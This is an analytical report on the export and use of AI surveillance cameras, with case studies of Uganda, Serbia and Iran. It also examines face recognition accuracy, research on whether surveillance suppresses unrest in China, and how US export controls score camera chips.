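Huawei's Safe City programme sells cameras in packages that typically include a command centre, the network that connects it to the cameras, software, and training for the officers who will use the system. By 2019 the programme had reached over 200 cities, including some in France and Germany, according to BusinessLive's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019), a Reuters report. DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* lists contracts in Kenya, Botswana, Mauritius and Zambia.

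Hikvision and Dahua, the two largest Chinese camera makers, produce cameras, recorders and management software, which local installers can combine into a city system or sell piece by piece to shops. That makes their sales harder to trace than Huawei's.

Many buyers lack the engineers to assemble a surveillance system and the cash to pay for it at once, so it matters that exporters sell a package. Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, describes a single offer of finance, installation, training and maintenance, along with a political partnership. Kenya bought its system after the Islamist group Al-Shabaab attacked the Westgate shopping mall in 2013 and killed dozens of people. Huawei offered real-time monitoring and face recognition, and the Export-Import Bank of China lent the money on easy terms. Jili argues that the hurry to buy weakened competition and transparency,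 and left Kenya dependent on Chinese suppliers and lenders. A government that has trained its officers on one company's software and built a control room around it will find it expensive to switch, even if the cameras are ordinary.

Ecuador bought a similar system, ECU-911, from Huawei and the Chinese state company CEIEC, with Chinese loans. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that it had about 4,300 cameras and 16 monitoring centres with more than 3,000 workers. Ecuadorian officials had gone to see Beijing's cameras before the 2008 Olympics and wanted their own. The footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency.

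Chinese state lending is common but doesn't seem to determine which countries buy AI cameras. Beraja and colleagues found no link between how much Chinese aid a country receives and how much Chinese surveillance AI it imports. They measured total aid, though, so their test could easily miss the effect of a loan for one camera system.

### Other sellers

Germany had the second most smart city deals, with 124 to China's 158. Japan's NEC has sold face recognition to police in India and Argentina. France's national police used video-search software from BriefCam for years before the news site Disclose revealed it in 2023. BriefCam is an Israeli company that Canon of Japan bought in 2018.

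Many systems mix suppliers. In Johannesburg, the private company Vumacam rents access to its street cameras to security firms. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022 that Vumacam used cameras from China's Hikvision and Sweden's Axis, with video management software from Denmark. An embargo on either Chinese or Western goods would not have stopped it, since each part has substitutes.

Buyers in democracies can be just as keen. South Africa's police want body cameras with face recognition, although no law there governs its use and the tender documents do not specify quantities (van Rooyen, 2026, *SAPS wants to deploy AI bodycams with facial recognition*).

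### Ten cameras per thousand people

The industry estimate of about 10 cameras per thousand residents in emerging regions, compared with about 100 in the United States and Britain, includes cameras in shops and homes. Police networks have far fewer cameras per resident. Kampala's first phase was about 3,200 cameras for a metropolitan area of roughly four million people, or less than one per thousand. Belgrade's planned 1,000 cameras would be about 0.6 per thousand.

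Low-density camera networks cannot follow a person through a city, but they can watch the main junctions and squares where demonstrations happen. Low density therefore protects protesters less than it protects people running errands.

Much of the demand for AI cameras comes from police forces that need help solving crimes, whatever their politics. A police chief who compares Kampala with London sees a shortage of cameras. Ugandan police recorded 4,497 homicides in 2018, nearly twice as many as five years earlier, and kidnappings for ransom had risen eightfold in a year, according to BusinessLive. The force had about half the officers that the UN recommends for the population and no forensic specialists, so detectives relied on witnesses. Cameras that record killers' faces would give them another source of evidence.

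### Uganda: cameras at a protest

Uganda's government ordered its camera network from Huawei after a series of gun murders, including that of a senior police officer in 2017. The order covered a national command centre, regional and mobile centres, cameras and communications equipment, according to Nile Post's *Gov't seeks to borrow 104 million dollars from Standard Chartered Bank*. It cost $126.2 million, of which the British bank Standard Chartered lent $104 million.

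Uganda's government borrowed from a lender in London to buy cameras from a Chinese company, although China's Export-Import Bank also lends to Uganda. The bank's loan for one phase of the country's national data network was worth RMB 1.05 billion, over 20 years at 2% interest, according to AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance. Members of parliament worried mostly about the camera loan's value for money. One opponent pointed out that about 400 of the cameras already in place did not work and that the loan would take 12 years to repay, according to Parliament of Uganda's *Parliament passes loan for CCTV network expansion*. Government figures supported the claim about broken cameras, showing that 1,310 of the 1,726 installed cameras worked.

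At $2.50 each, vision chips for all 3,233 planned cameras would cost $8,000, or 0.006% of the project.

The first phase of the system still relied on 522 operators and 50 commanders in 83 monitoring centres, according to Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda*. If each round-the-clock post takes five people, the operators can fill about 104 posts, each with some 31 cameras, which is too many to watch properly. Police said that the network had face recognition, but the case study mentions only 20 facial recognition cameras in the second phase. It also reports that the police planned to connect the network to the tax, identity and immigration databases.

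On 18 November 2020, Ugandan police arrested two presidential candidates, including the musician Bobi Wine, and protests broke out. Over two days 54 people died, according to the human rights report *Uganda 2020*. The police then searched for participants and confirmed that they used the Huawei cameras to do so.

Reports differ on how much the cameras helped Ugandan police find suspects. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* reports that police used the images to track down more than 836 suspects. A copy of the original Quartz Africa article in the AI Incident Database reports that the cameras helped find only some of the 836, which is probably accurate. Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020), published during the unrest, describes police using recordings, undercover agents,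 and detainees' help in identifying accomplices, but does not mention face recognition.

The best-known African case of AI cameras being used against protesters may not have involved much AI, since recorded video and several hundred officers would have been enough for the arrests. The arrests were just as serious either way, and opposition leaders had predicted this use of the cameras a year earlier.

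In 2019, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians helped Ugandan intelligence officers break into Bobi Wine's encrypted messages. Huawei called the allegations unfounded. If the report is right, the security services gained more from the technicians' help with accessing a phone than from Huawei's cameras.

Uganda's national CCTV network helped manage 42,417 incidents from 2018 to early 2025, and officers used its footage to investigate 6,688 cases, according to police figures in Kampala Post's *Police Seeks $62M to Expand National CCTV Network* (2025). That is roughly a thousand investigations a year in a country of more than 40 million people. Police now want $62 million for more cameras and a bigger data centre. A minister told parliament that the network was not linked to private cameras because no law provided for it.

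A sceptic could point to a 2016 case in which robbers killed a guard at a Ugandan human rights group. The group gave the police its own video of the crime. Months later, the police said they had lost the file.

Uganda has since bought a second tracking system that barely needs cameras. A Moscow-based company is fitting vehicles with digital number plates under a $257 million contract, about twice the price of the Huawei project. *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight* (Kimathi, 2026) gives the contract price and reports that ministers questioned about the deal praised the police cameras. Parliament has found that each installation also includes a tracking device with its own SIM card, according to *Uganda is tracking its vehicles* (2026), an opinion article by the digital rights group Thraets. No published rule limits who may look up a car's location or how long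 the location history is kept.

### Belgrade: a system without a law

In 2019 Serbia's interior minister announced that Belgrade would get 1,000 Huawei cameras at 800 locations, with software to recognise faces and number plates. Huawei could point to a case from 2014, when the suspect in a fatal Belgrade hit-and-run fled to China and Chinese police found him within days of receiving his photograph.

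Critics of Serbian President Aleksandar Vučić say that the police have leaked video of protests to friendly media, which published it with participants' names. The police deny any abuse. Vučić has boasted that the police can count "each head" at a demonstration, according to CBS News' *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse*. Counting heads doesn't identify anyone, and leaking a recording takes no AI, but both can still frighten people who are deciding whether to attend.

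The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, almost immediately asked the ministry for its contracts and for evidence that it needed the system. Volunteers in a campaign called Thousands of Cameras mapped the devices as they went up. Serbia's data protection law follows the European Union's, so the ministry had to assess the risks to people's rights before processing biometric data. It submitted an assessment in 2019, and the data protection commissioner rejected it as inadequate.

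The government then tried to change the law. A 2021 draft police bill would have allowed biometric surveillance in public places, but ministers withdrew it after protests at home and criticism from abroad. They withdrew a second draft at the end of 2022.

Officially, the cameras are in place and live face recognition is off. Outsiders cannot check this because any face search would run on police servers. If the official position is even roughly true, a few lawyers and volunteers held back a function that the government had already paid for, despite the availability of cheap chips.

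The clearest evidence of surveillance against Serbian activists concerns their phones. In December 2024 Amnesty International published evidence that police and intelligence officers had used tools from Cellebrite, an Israeli company, to unlock activists' and journalists' phones, and had installed spyware on some of the phones.

### Iran: number plates and headscarves

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. Enforcing the law with patrols became politically dangerous after September 2022, when Mahsa Amini died in morality police custody and protests spread across the country. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras instead.

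Much of this enforcement works through cars. When the police identify a car carrying an unveiled woman, they text its registered owner a warning or an order to take the car off the road. The police said that by mid-June 2023 they had sent almost a million warnings and more than 133,000 such orders, and had confiscated 2,000 cars. The method is crude because the owner may not have been in the car, but it let Iran punish people on a large scale without accurate face recognition.

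In March 2025, a UN fact-finding mission described a more basic tool that relies on people instead of cameras. Police and approved members of the public can use an app called Nazer to report an unveiled woman in a vehicle by entering the plate, place and time, and the system texts the vehicle's owner. The mission also reported drones over public places and face recognition at the gate of a Tehran university.

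Some of Iran's surveillance equipment is Chinese. In 2021 the trade publication IPVM reported that Tiandy, a camera maker in Tianjin, had a five-year contract in Iran and that its customers there included the Revolutionary Guard and the police. The US later restricted exports to the company. No public evidence links a particular make of camera to the dress-code fines. The rule that women must cover their hair dates from the years after the 1979 revolution, decades before Tiandy's contract.

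In Iran, politics has limited dress-code enforcement more than technology has. The government shelved a harsher dress-code law due to take effect in December 2024 because it feared new protests. In January 2026, security forces killed thousands of people while suppressing a nationwide uprising. Later reports described officials using camera footage and phone data to find participants, but cameras played little part in the killing.

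The network later proved useful to Iran's enemies. Israel fought a twelve-day war against Iran in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 it killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in an air strike. The *Financial Times* reported soon afterwards that Israeli intelligence had had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years, including one that showed where the bodyguards of senior officials parked. Any government that fills its capital with networked cameras also gives foreign spies a target, and cheap devices that nobody updates are the easiest to break into.

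### Exported model or local order?

One interpretation is that China exports a way of governing. In *China is Exporting its AI Surveillance State*, an article for the British think tank RUSI, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman argue that China's trade with the developing world is working against democracy. China's police paid for the technology's development, Chinese companies sell it with training, and state banks sometimes lend the money. Buyers get tools that engineers refined for a state that does not tolerate organised opposition.

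Jili argues that governments buy surveillance systems for their own reasons, namely crime, terrorism, weak police forces and public pressure for visible action, and that American warnings about China miss this. Many officials in Africa see the warnings as geopolitically motivated, especially when Western and Israeli firms sell spyware. In September 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly looking for ways to counter Huawei's expansion on the continent, according to TechCentral's *US in move to counter Huawei in Africa* (2026). Jili finds little evidence, however, that the systems have reduced crime or terrorism.

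Demand from the buying governments explains the purchases better than a push from Beijing. Uganda's government used a Chinese supplier, a British lender and a Russian tracking company, which looks like shopping around. Iran's dress code and Uganda's treatment of opposition candidates both predate the cameras. Countries that receive more Chinese aid don't buy more of the technology, as we would expect if Beijing were pushing it through its aid programme.

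Ecuador's officials wanted a system because they had seen one in Beijing, and Kenya's loan terms made it possible to sign before anyone asked hard questions. Sellers seem to have the most influence over how much a government buys and how little scrutiny the purchase gets. Serbia had much the same supplier and equipment as Uganda, but it also had a data protection law that a small group of campaigners could use. Officially, its police still do not use facial recognition on their 1,000 cameras.

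## How accurate are these systems, and do they help governments keep control?

Some of the alerts that face recognition systems send to police identify the wrong person. The best software makes very few mistakes on good photographs but more on images of people crossing a street. How much those mistakes hinder police depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd and whether officers have to answer for wrongful stops.

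### Tests on good photographs

NIST, the US standards institute, tests one-to-many search by running companies' software against databases of millions of faces. The software can fail to find a person who is in the database, or it can return a match for somebody who isn't. Raising the similarity threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, so a miss rate means little without the false match rate. NIST therefore compares how many people each system misses at the same false match rate. In 2023 the limit was three false matches per 1,000 searches, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

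By July 2024, software from Japan's NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found when limited to one false match per 1,000 searches, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Results have improved since. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it came first in most of NIST's August 2026 tests, one of which used a database of 12 million people. Its errors on visa photographs had fallen by more than 40% in a year, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

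These tests mostly use photographs taken to identify someone. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes the main test set as 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photographs of 12.3 million people. For a mugshot, the subject stands about two metres from the camera and is usually told to look at it. NIST notes that this matters because the vertical angle between face and camera affects most algorithms.

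### The same task on a street

A lamp-post camera films people from several metres above while they are moving, half turned away or reading their phones, and the lighting changes with the position of the sun. The watchlist photograph may also be old, and NIST (2021) found that misses increase with the number of years between two photographs of the same person.

Face recognition accuracy falls most when the head is turned. In a 2020 NIST test that compared side views with frontal photographs, software from the American company Paravision missed 39% of people at one false match per 1,000 searches, according to Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment*. That was one of the best results in the world on that test. Newer software does better, but cameras that capture only profiles still work poorly for finding people.

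In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the London police's live facial recognition system, which runs NEC software, in a more realistic setting. Volunteers on a watchlist walked past the cameras, and the system identified 89% of them. The 11% it missed was about 70 times the share that NEC's software missed in NIST's 2024 test, though part of that gap is because the police system used an older version of the software and a much stricter threshold for declaring a match.

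Police trials say more about false alerts, because officers discover most of them when they speak to the person.

| Trial | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | about 300,000 |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1.38 million | 9 | about 150,000 |
| British Transport Police, London stations, 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | about 330,000 |
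| Sussex, England | 180,000 | 0 | none yet |

The London figures come from the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, and the Sussex figures from Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The Australian figures come from *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 61 correct alerts. But at London's error rate, scanning 180,000 faces would produce a false alert only about half the time, so Sussex's short clean record doesn't show that its system is better.

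None of these trials measured how many wanted people the system missed, because the police do not know who walked past unnoticed. The station trial produced no correct alerts, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group that opposes the technology. Either nobody on the watchlist used those stations while the cameras were running, or the system missed those who did.

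### Errors fall unevenly

NIST has found that false matches can be ten or even a hundred times as common in some demographic groups as in others, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026). NIST measures this by setting a threshold that gives white men a certain false match rate, then applying the same threshold to everyone else. Networks trained on few examples of a group tend to place its members' embeddings too close together, so two strangers from that group get a higher similarity score. A police force normally uses one threshold for everybody, so a setting that is strict for one group can be loose for another.

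CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) reports that, in the research behind a trial of face search on London officers' phones, the false positive rate was highest for Black women, at 9.9%. A false positive is especially serious in this setting because the officer already has the person in front of them.

Eight of the ten people whom London's live cameras wrongly flagged were Black. The Metropolitan Police said that the sample was very small and the difference not statistically significant, but the imbalance does appear significant when compared with the likely makeup of the crowd. About 13.5% of Londoners are Black. Police often put the cameras in districts with a higher share, but even if 40% of passers-by were Black, eight or more of ten random errors would involve Black people only about 1% of the time. The force may have compared the false alerts with something other than the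 crowd, such as the ethnicity of everyone the system flagged.

### A million faces and twenty wanted people

Suppose a million people pass a city's cameras in a day. Twenty are on the watchlist, and the system finds 18 of them, close to the rate the National Physical Laboratory measured. The share of alerts that are right is:

correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alerts) = 18 ÷ (18 + f × 1,000,000)

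If about a million people who are not on the list pass by, and the system wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them, it produces 1,000 false alerts. With 18 correct alerts, only 1.8% of the 1,018 total are right. If it wrongly flags one in 100,000, there are 10 false alerts and 64% of all alerts are right. False and correct alerts are equally common when the system wrongly flags about one in 55,000.

The false alert limit of one in 1,000 in NEC's 2024 result therefore makes sense for a detective who searches for one face and looks through the results, but it would give officers on a street too many false alerts to handle. Similarly, at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts Welsh police received were wrong. At London's recent false alert rate of one in 300,000, the example city would have about three false alerts a day, and 85% of its alerts would be right.

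Wanted people were also much more common in London than in the example. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the London cameras led to 962 arrests that year. That is about 300 arrests per million faces, and the true number of wanted people must have been higher. Almost any decent system looks good when the watchlist is long and the high street is busy. If a city looked for one dissident instead of twenty suspects, its false alert rate would be no lower, and at London's error rate only about one alert in five would be right.

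Longer watchlists also produce more false alerts, because each passer-by is compared with more faces. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, at a slightly looser threshold than the London police now use, the system wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the list, and one in 6,000 with 10,000. If errors kept growing in proportion, a register of a million residents would give a false match for one face in 60. In practice, the passer-by is usually in such a register too, and their own entry usually scores higher than a stranger's. Still, identifying everyone who crosses a road is much harder than looking for a short list of suspects, and the good results from British trials are weak evidence of how well that would work.

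### Who has to answer for a mistake?

In London, an officer who stops the wrong person may face a complaint, bad press or a lawsuit. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers held and questioned after a false alert in 2024, took the force to court. The police won in 2026, and their commissioner pointed out in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that there had been just 12 false alerts in more than three million faces the year before. The number was that low because the police had set a high threshold and had officers check each alert before acting, but these precautions also mean that they miss more wanted people.

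A police force that doesn't have to justify its stops can instead loosen the threshold, stop all 1,018 people and release most of them a few hours later. If some of the protest-day stops in Moscow's metro were mistakes, those mistakes harmed the passengers, who also missed the demonstration and may stay at home next time.

Errors still burden an authoritarian force, because its officers have to make the stops. ChinaFile's *The Police's Strength Is Limited, but the People's Strength Is Boundless* describes China's police as so undersized and underfunded that volunteer groups help with patrols. A thousand false alerts a day would wear out the officers at a police station in any country. Once officers can keep up with the errors, an authoritarian force stops caring about them, but a force that answers to courts has to keep reducing them.

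That restraint works better when police use live facial recognition from a van than when detectives search recorded images. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report on these searches by Britain's police inspectorate. The inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. Others had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) describes officers in Florida who treated a list of similar faces as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. New York's police ran about 26,000 searches, and about a third of them skipped a supervisor's check, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). A search like this returns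 whoever looks most similar, even if the culprit isn't in the database, so the check is the main protection for the person who comes up first.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

A government that wants to prevent protests cares less about a surveillance system's accuracy than about whether it prevents them. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful study of whether these systems do. The economists combined 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. They then picked out the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition companies.

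The first question was whether unrest leads police to buy more surveillance technology. A prefecture, roughly a city and its surrounding countryside, bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest rose, but only slightly more in the quarters before. It also bought more high-resolution cameras.

The second question, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, is much harder. Restless places buy more of the technology, so a simple comparison would make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The researchers used the weather to get around this. People are more likely to take to the streets on some days than others, and nobody in the police controls a thunderstorm. From 18 weather measures, a statistical procedure picked out the conditions that went with local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in the country. The team then estimated:

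unrest = β₁ · AI + β₂ · weather + β₃ · (weather × AI) + controls

"AI" is the stock of facial recognition that the local police had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" is how favourable the weather was for unrest. If the technology works, β₃ should be negative, meaning that the same weather produces less unrest where the police own more facial recognition. The controls account for permanent differences between prefectures and for changes over time that affect the whole country. The estimates below are in standard deviations.

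| What the team estimated | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI purchases after a rise in unrest | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The same, using only unrest that the weather predicts | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Camera purchases after a rise in unrest | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Effect of favourable weather on unrest (β₂) | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Change in that effect with more police AI (β₃) | −0.23 | 0.12 |
| Change with more police AI and cameras together | −0.57 | 0.23 |
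| Change with more AI bought by other agencies | −0.04 | 0.03 |

A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of favourable weather on protests by a quarter, and AI together with cameras cut it by more than half. High-resolution cameras alone had no such effect. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The main estimate is only about twice its standard error, although it grows slightly with extra controls. Unrest is also very unevenly spread. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few places with frequent unrest probably strongly influence the estimate. The events include demands and threats as well as protests, though the results are similar for each type.

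The study also covers the companies that sell these systems. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of nearly half, and some of the extra products were for commercial customers. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting as companies whose first contract came from another part of government. So a protest in one Chinese city can improve the products that police forces abroad buy.

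### Arrests, and protests that moved down the road

Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) covers an earlier period, before face recognition was common. China's Ministry of Public Security connected police databases in the first phase of its Golden Shield programme, then tried out street camera systems in about 660 counties and city districts, in three waves that finished in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu compared the number of political prisoners in pilot counties and elsewhere, before and after the cameras arrived. The two groups had followed almost identical trends before the cameras.

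Afterwards, pilot counties each had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. The rate nearly doubled, but from a very low level. Across 660 counties, the increase comes to about 66 people a year. The gap between pilot and other counties had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents they wanted, or that people may have learned to hide.

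Counties that finished the database phase early spent between 4% and 12% more on public security than the others, and their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its opponents has to keep the whole population reasonably content, while one that can will find it cheaper to arrest a few people.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented in August 2026, separates the effect of cameras from that of recognition software more clearly. The researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million Chinese street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. Protests were less common within about 200 metres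 of the most heavily watched spots, but there were signs of a slight increase at 200 to 400 metres, possibly because people gathered nearby instead.

Xu found that cameras raised arrests, while the two later studies found that cameras alone did not reduce protest. These results are compatible because Xu's cameras fed a police system that already had photographs, identity numbers and a list of people to watch, so officers could identify the people on camera. Without those records, cameras mostly lead people to go somewhere else.

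The contracts in *AI-tocracy* run from 2013 to 2019, so cheap vision chips can't have caused the effect. They didn't make the Xinjiang or Moscow systems possible either. But they could enlarge the effect, since both later studies found that recognition has a larger effect when there are more cameras.

### Crime, and the popularity of cameras

The evidence that cameras reduce crime is stronger than critics sometimes admit. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially crime in public view. It estimated the cost at about $6,373 per crime prevented. Cities that need cameras most may buy the most, so the study relied on differences in camera numbers that came from having a camera manufacturer nearby.

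A possible weakness of that method is that Hangzhou, where Hikvision and Dahua have their headquarters, is also home to Alipay, and people who pay by phone carry less cash for thieves to take. The crime figures are also uncertain, because ChinaFile reports that crime in China is much higher than official statistics suggest.

Cameras can deter crime without AI or anyone watching. When Medellín, Colombia, installed cameras in a nearly random pattern, crimes and arrests both fell nearby, with no sign that crime had moved elsewhere, according to *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (2021). The city had not added staff to monitor the cameras and prosecutors could not use the footage, so offenders seem to have reacted to the sight of the cameras.

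The evidence that face recognition reduces crime is weak. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports that a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, London, led to 173 arrests, and that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before. A fall of that size in one district could have several causes, so crediting the cameras would require a comparison with similar districts. The arrests are stronger evidence of the cameras' effect, since many of those arrested had been avoiding the police.

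If cameras do reduce crime, they can also help a government by making it more popular. Ma and colleagues found that people in more heavily watched cities were more satisfied with the government and felt safer. In *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, Liang, Liu and colleagues found that cameras made local residents in China feel safer, but reassured migrants only if they had strong social ties. It is hard to tell how much of this satisfaction is sincere, because people in an authoritarian state may not answer a survey honestly.

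### Self-censorship

Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, measured self-censorship in a 2023 online survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Some respondents first read a reminder that the government might be able to see what they do online. They were 3.3 percentage points less likely than a control group to answer politically sensitive questions. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among those who did not. Promising respondents that encryption protected their answers made no measurable difference.

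The experiment concerned online monitoring, and street cameras may frighten people less because they don't pick up speech. The survey's one-sentence reminder was also milder than a police summons. But the best-informed people reacted most, and they are probably also the most able to organise an opposition.

People's fear of surveillance may fade. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people noticeably more compliant with the authorities, but the effect shrank as they got used to it and revised their view of the risk. Reinforcing the surveillance later did not restore the initial increase. This resembles the narrowing gap in arrests that Xu found, and suggests that a government relying on the presence of cameras alone will get less from them every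 year.

### Would the protests have stopped anyway?

The weather is random, but prefectures choose how much facial recognition to buy. A police chief who buys it after a riot may also detain the organisers, recruit informers and put pressure on the local press, and any of these could reduce unrest. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations. Neither past unrest nor leaders' chances of promotion changed how a prefecture reacted to the weather. Allowing for police hiring left the main estimate almost unchanged. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other agencies had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that well-run places buy more technology and also have fewer protests. This last test is limited, because the estimates for police and non-police AI are only about one and a half standard errors apart.

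Procurement databases don't record informers or quiet detentions, so the objection partly stands. But part of it just describes how the technology works. If the police use face recognition to identify an organiser and then detain them, the detention ends the protest, but the police knew whom to detain because of the technology.

Protests moving elsewhere cannot explain why whole cities with facial recognition had fewer of them, because the displacement in the street-photograph study was weak and stopped within 400 metres. Grievances could still have moved into forms that cameras don't record, such as petitions, online complaints or work slowdowns. A government worried about crowds would consider that a success. Chinese planning documents for the Sharp Eyes programme express concern about people who "stir up trouble, and assemble illegally", according to ChinaFile.

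A third problem is that buying a system does not guarantee that it works. About a quarter of Uganda's first cameras did not work, and Hong Kong's went more than a year without servers. The Chinese data count purchases, and some of that equipment must have gone unused. But unused systems should make the measured effect smaller, because they are counted and do nothing. If the estimated effect is real, the systems that worked had a larger effect than the average suggests. This reasoning fails only if buying the equipment is a sign of a wider crackdown, which is the first objection again.

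Surveillance data is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and China's police get more alerts than their officers can follow up. According to hiring records, local police forces were recruiting fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrols. This is consistent with police using the software to decide where to send the officers they have. Visiting a few dozen known organisers before an anniversary would take far fewer officers than following up every camera alert.

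## What do export controls cover, and what did they do to Chinese camera makers?

In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to Hikvision and Dahua, the world's two largest makers of security cameras. Hikvision's revenue grew in each of the next five years. Separate US restrictions on Huawei disrupted the camera industry much more, because Huawei owned HiSilicon, then the dominant supplier of camera chips.

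Export controls are rules on what a company may send abroad without a licence. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them for dual-use goods. Even a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if it contains enough controlled American parts or, in cases that BIS has specified, if it was made with American equipment.

### Product, buyer or purpose

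An item control depends on what the product is. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, with a technical description of each and the countries to which exporting it requires a licence. One old group, "crime control" goods, includes fingerprint equipment and lie detectors, and US law has blocked their sale to China since shortly after the 1989 Tiananmen killings. The group does not include ordinary street cameras or face recognition software.

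An end-user control depends on who receives the product. The best-known American example is the Entity List, which names companies, institutes and government bodies that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on it. They can add a name by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one.

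An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the product. Under one that BIS issued in November 2026, a seller of advanced AI chips needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Recommender systems for online shops and social media are exempt. No American end-use control covers mass surveillance.

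### Why a camera chip scores 8

BIS sorts AI chips by a score called total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the TOPS figure on the chip's datasheet. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip multiplies. HiSilicon's Hi3516CV610, the camera chip in the example of the woman in the red coat, has a peak speed of 1 TOPS, so at 8 bits it scores 1 × 8 = 8.

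The main threshold is 4,800. The table compares several chips with it, assuming that the makers quote their speeds at 8 bits.

| Chip | Peak speed (TOPS) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon Hi3516CV610 | 1 | 8 |
| SigmaStar's flagship camera chip | 3.2 | 26 |
| SigmaStar's flagship recorder chip | 8 | 64 |
| AI accelerator in an iPhone 16 | 35 | 280 |
| Threshold for a licence | 600 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip | about 2,000 | about 15,800 |

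Quoting a chip's speed at a different bit length makes little difference to its score. A chip that handles twice as many 4-bit numbers per second as 8-bit numbers gets the same score for both, and BIS uses the highest score a chip can reach.

A second test covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. It applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Cheap chips can be quite dense. A 4 TOPS chip on 10 square millimetres of silicon would have a density of 3.2, which is in the range that BIS restricts for some larger chips, but it isn't covered because its TPP is below the 1,600 minimum.

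BIS's notes to the rule list "vision processors" among the kinds of chip that the entry can cover. But another note exempts any chip that scores below 4,800 and isn't designed or marketed for data centres. A camera chip would therefore lose the exemption only if it were 600 times as fast as the Hi3516CV610.

Counting the chips' combined performance doesn't help much either. In the example city of one million people, 10,000 cameras with 1 TOPS each have a combined TPP of 80,000, about the same as five Nvidia H100s. The data-centre rule of November 2026 applies only above a TPP of 12 million, or 1.5 million such cameras. A threshold low enough to cover a single camera chip would also cover almost every new smartphone.

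The 4,800 figure first appeared in October 2022, in a rule that also tested how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the entry to use the simpler tests described above.
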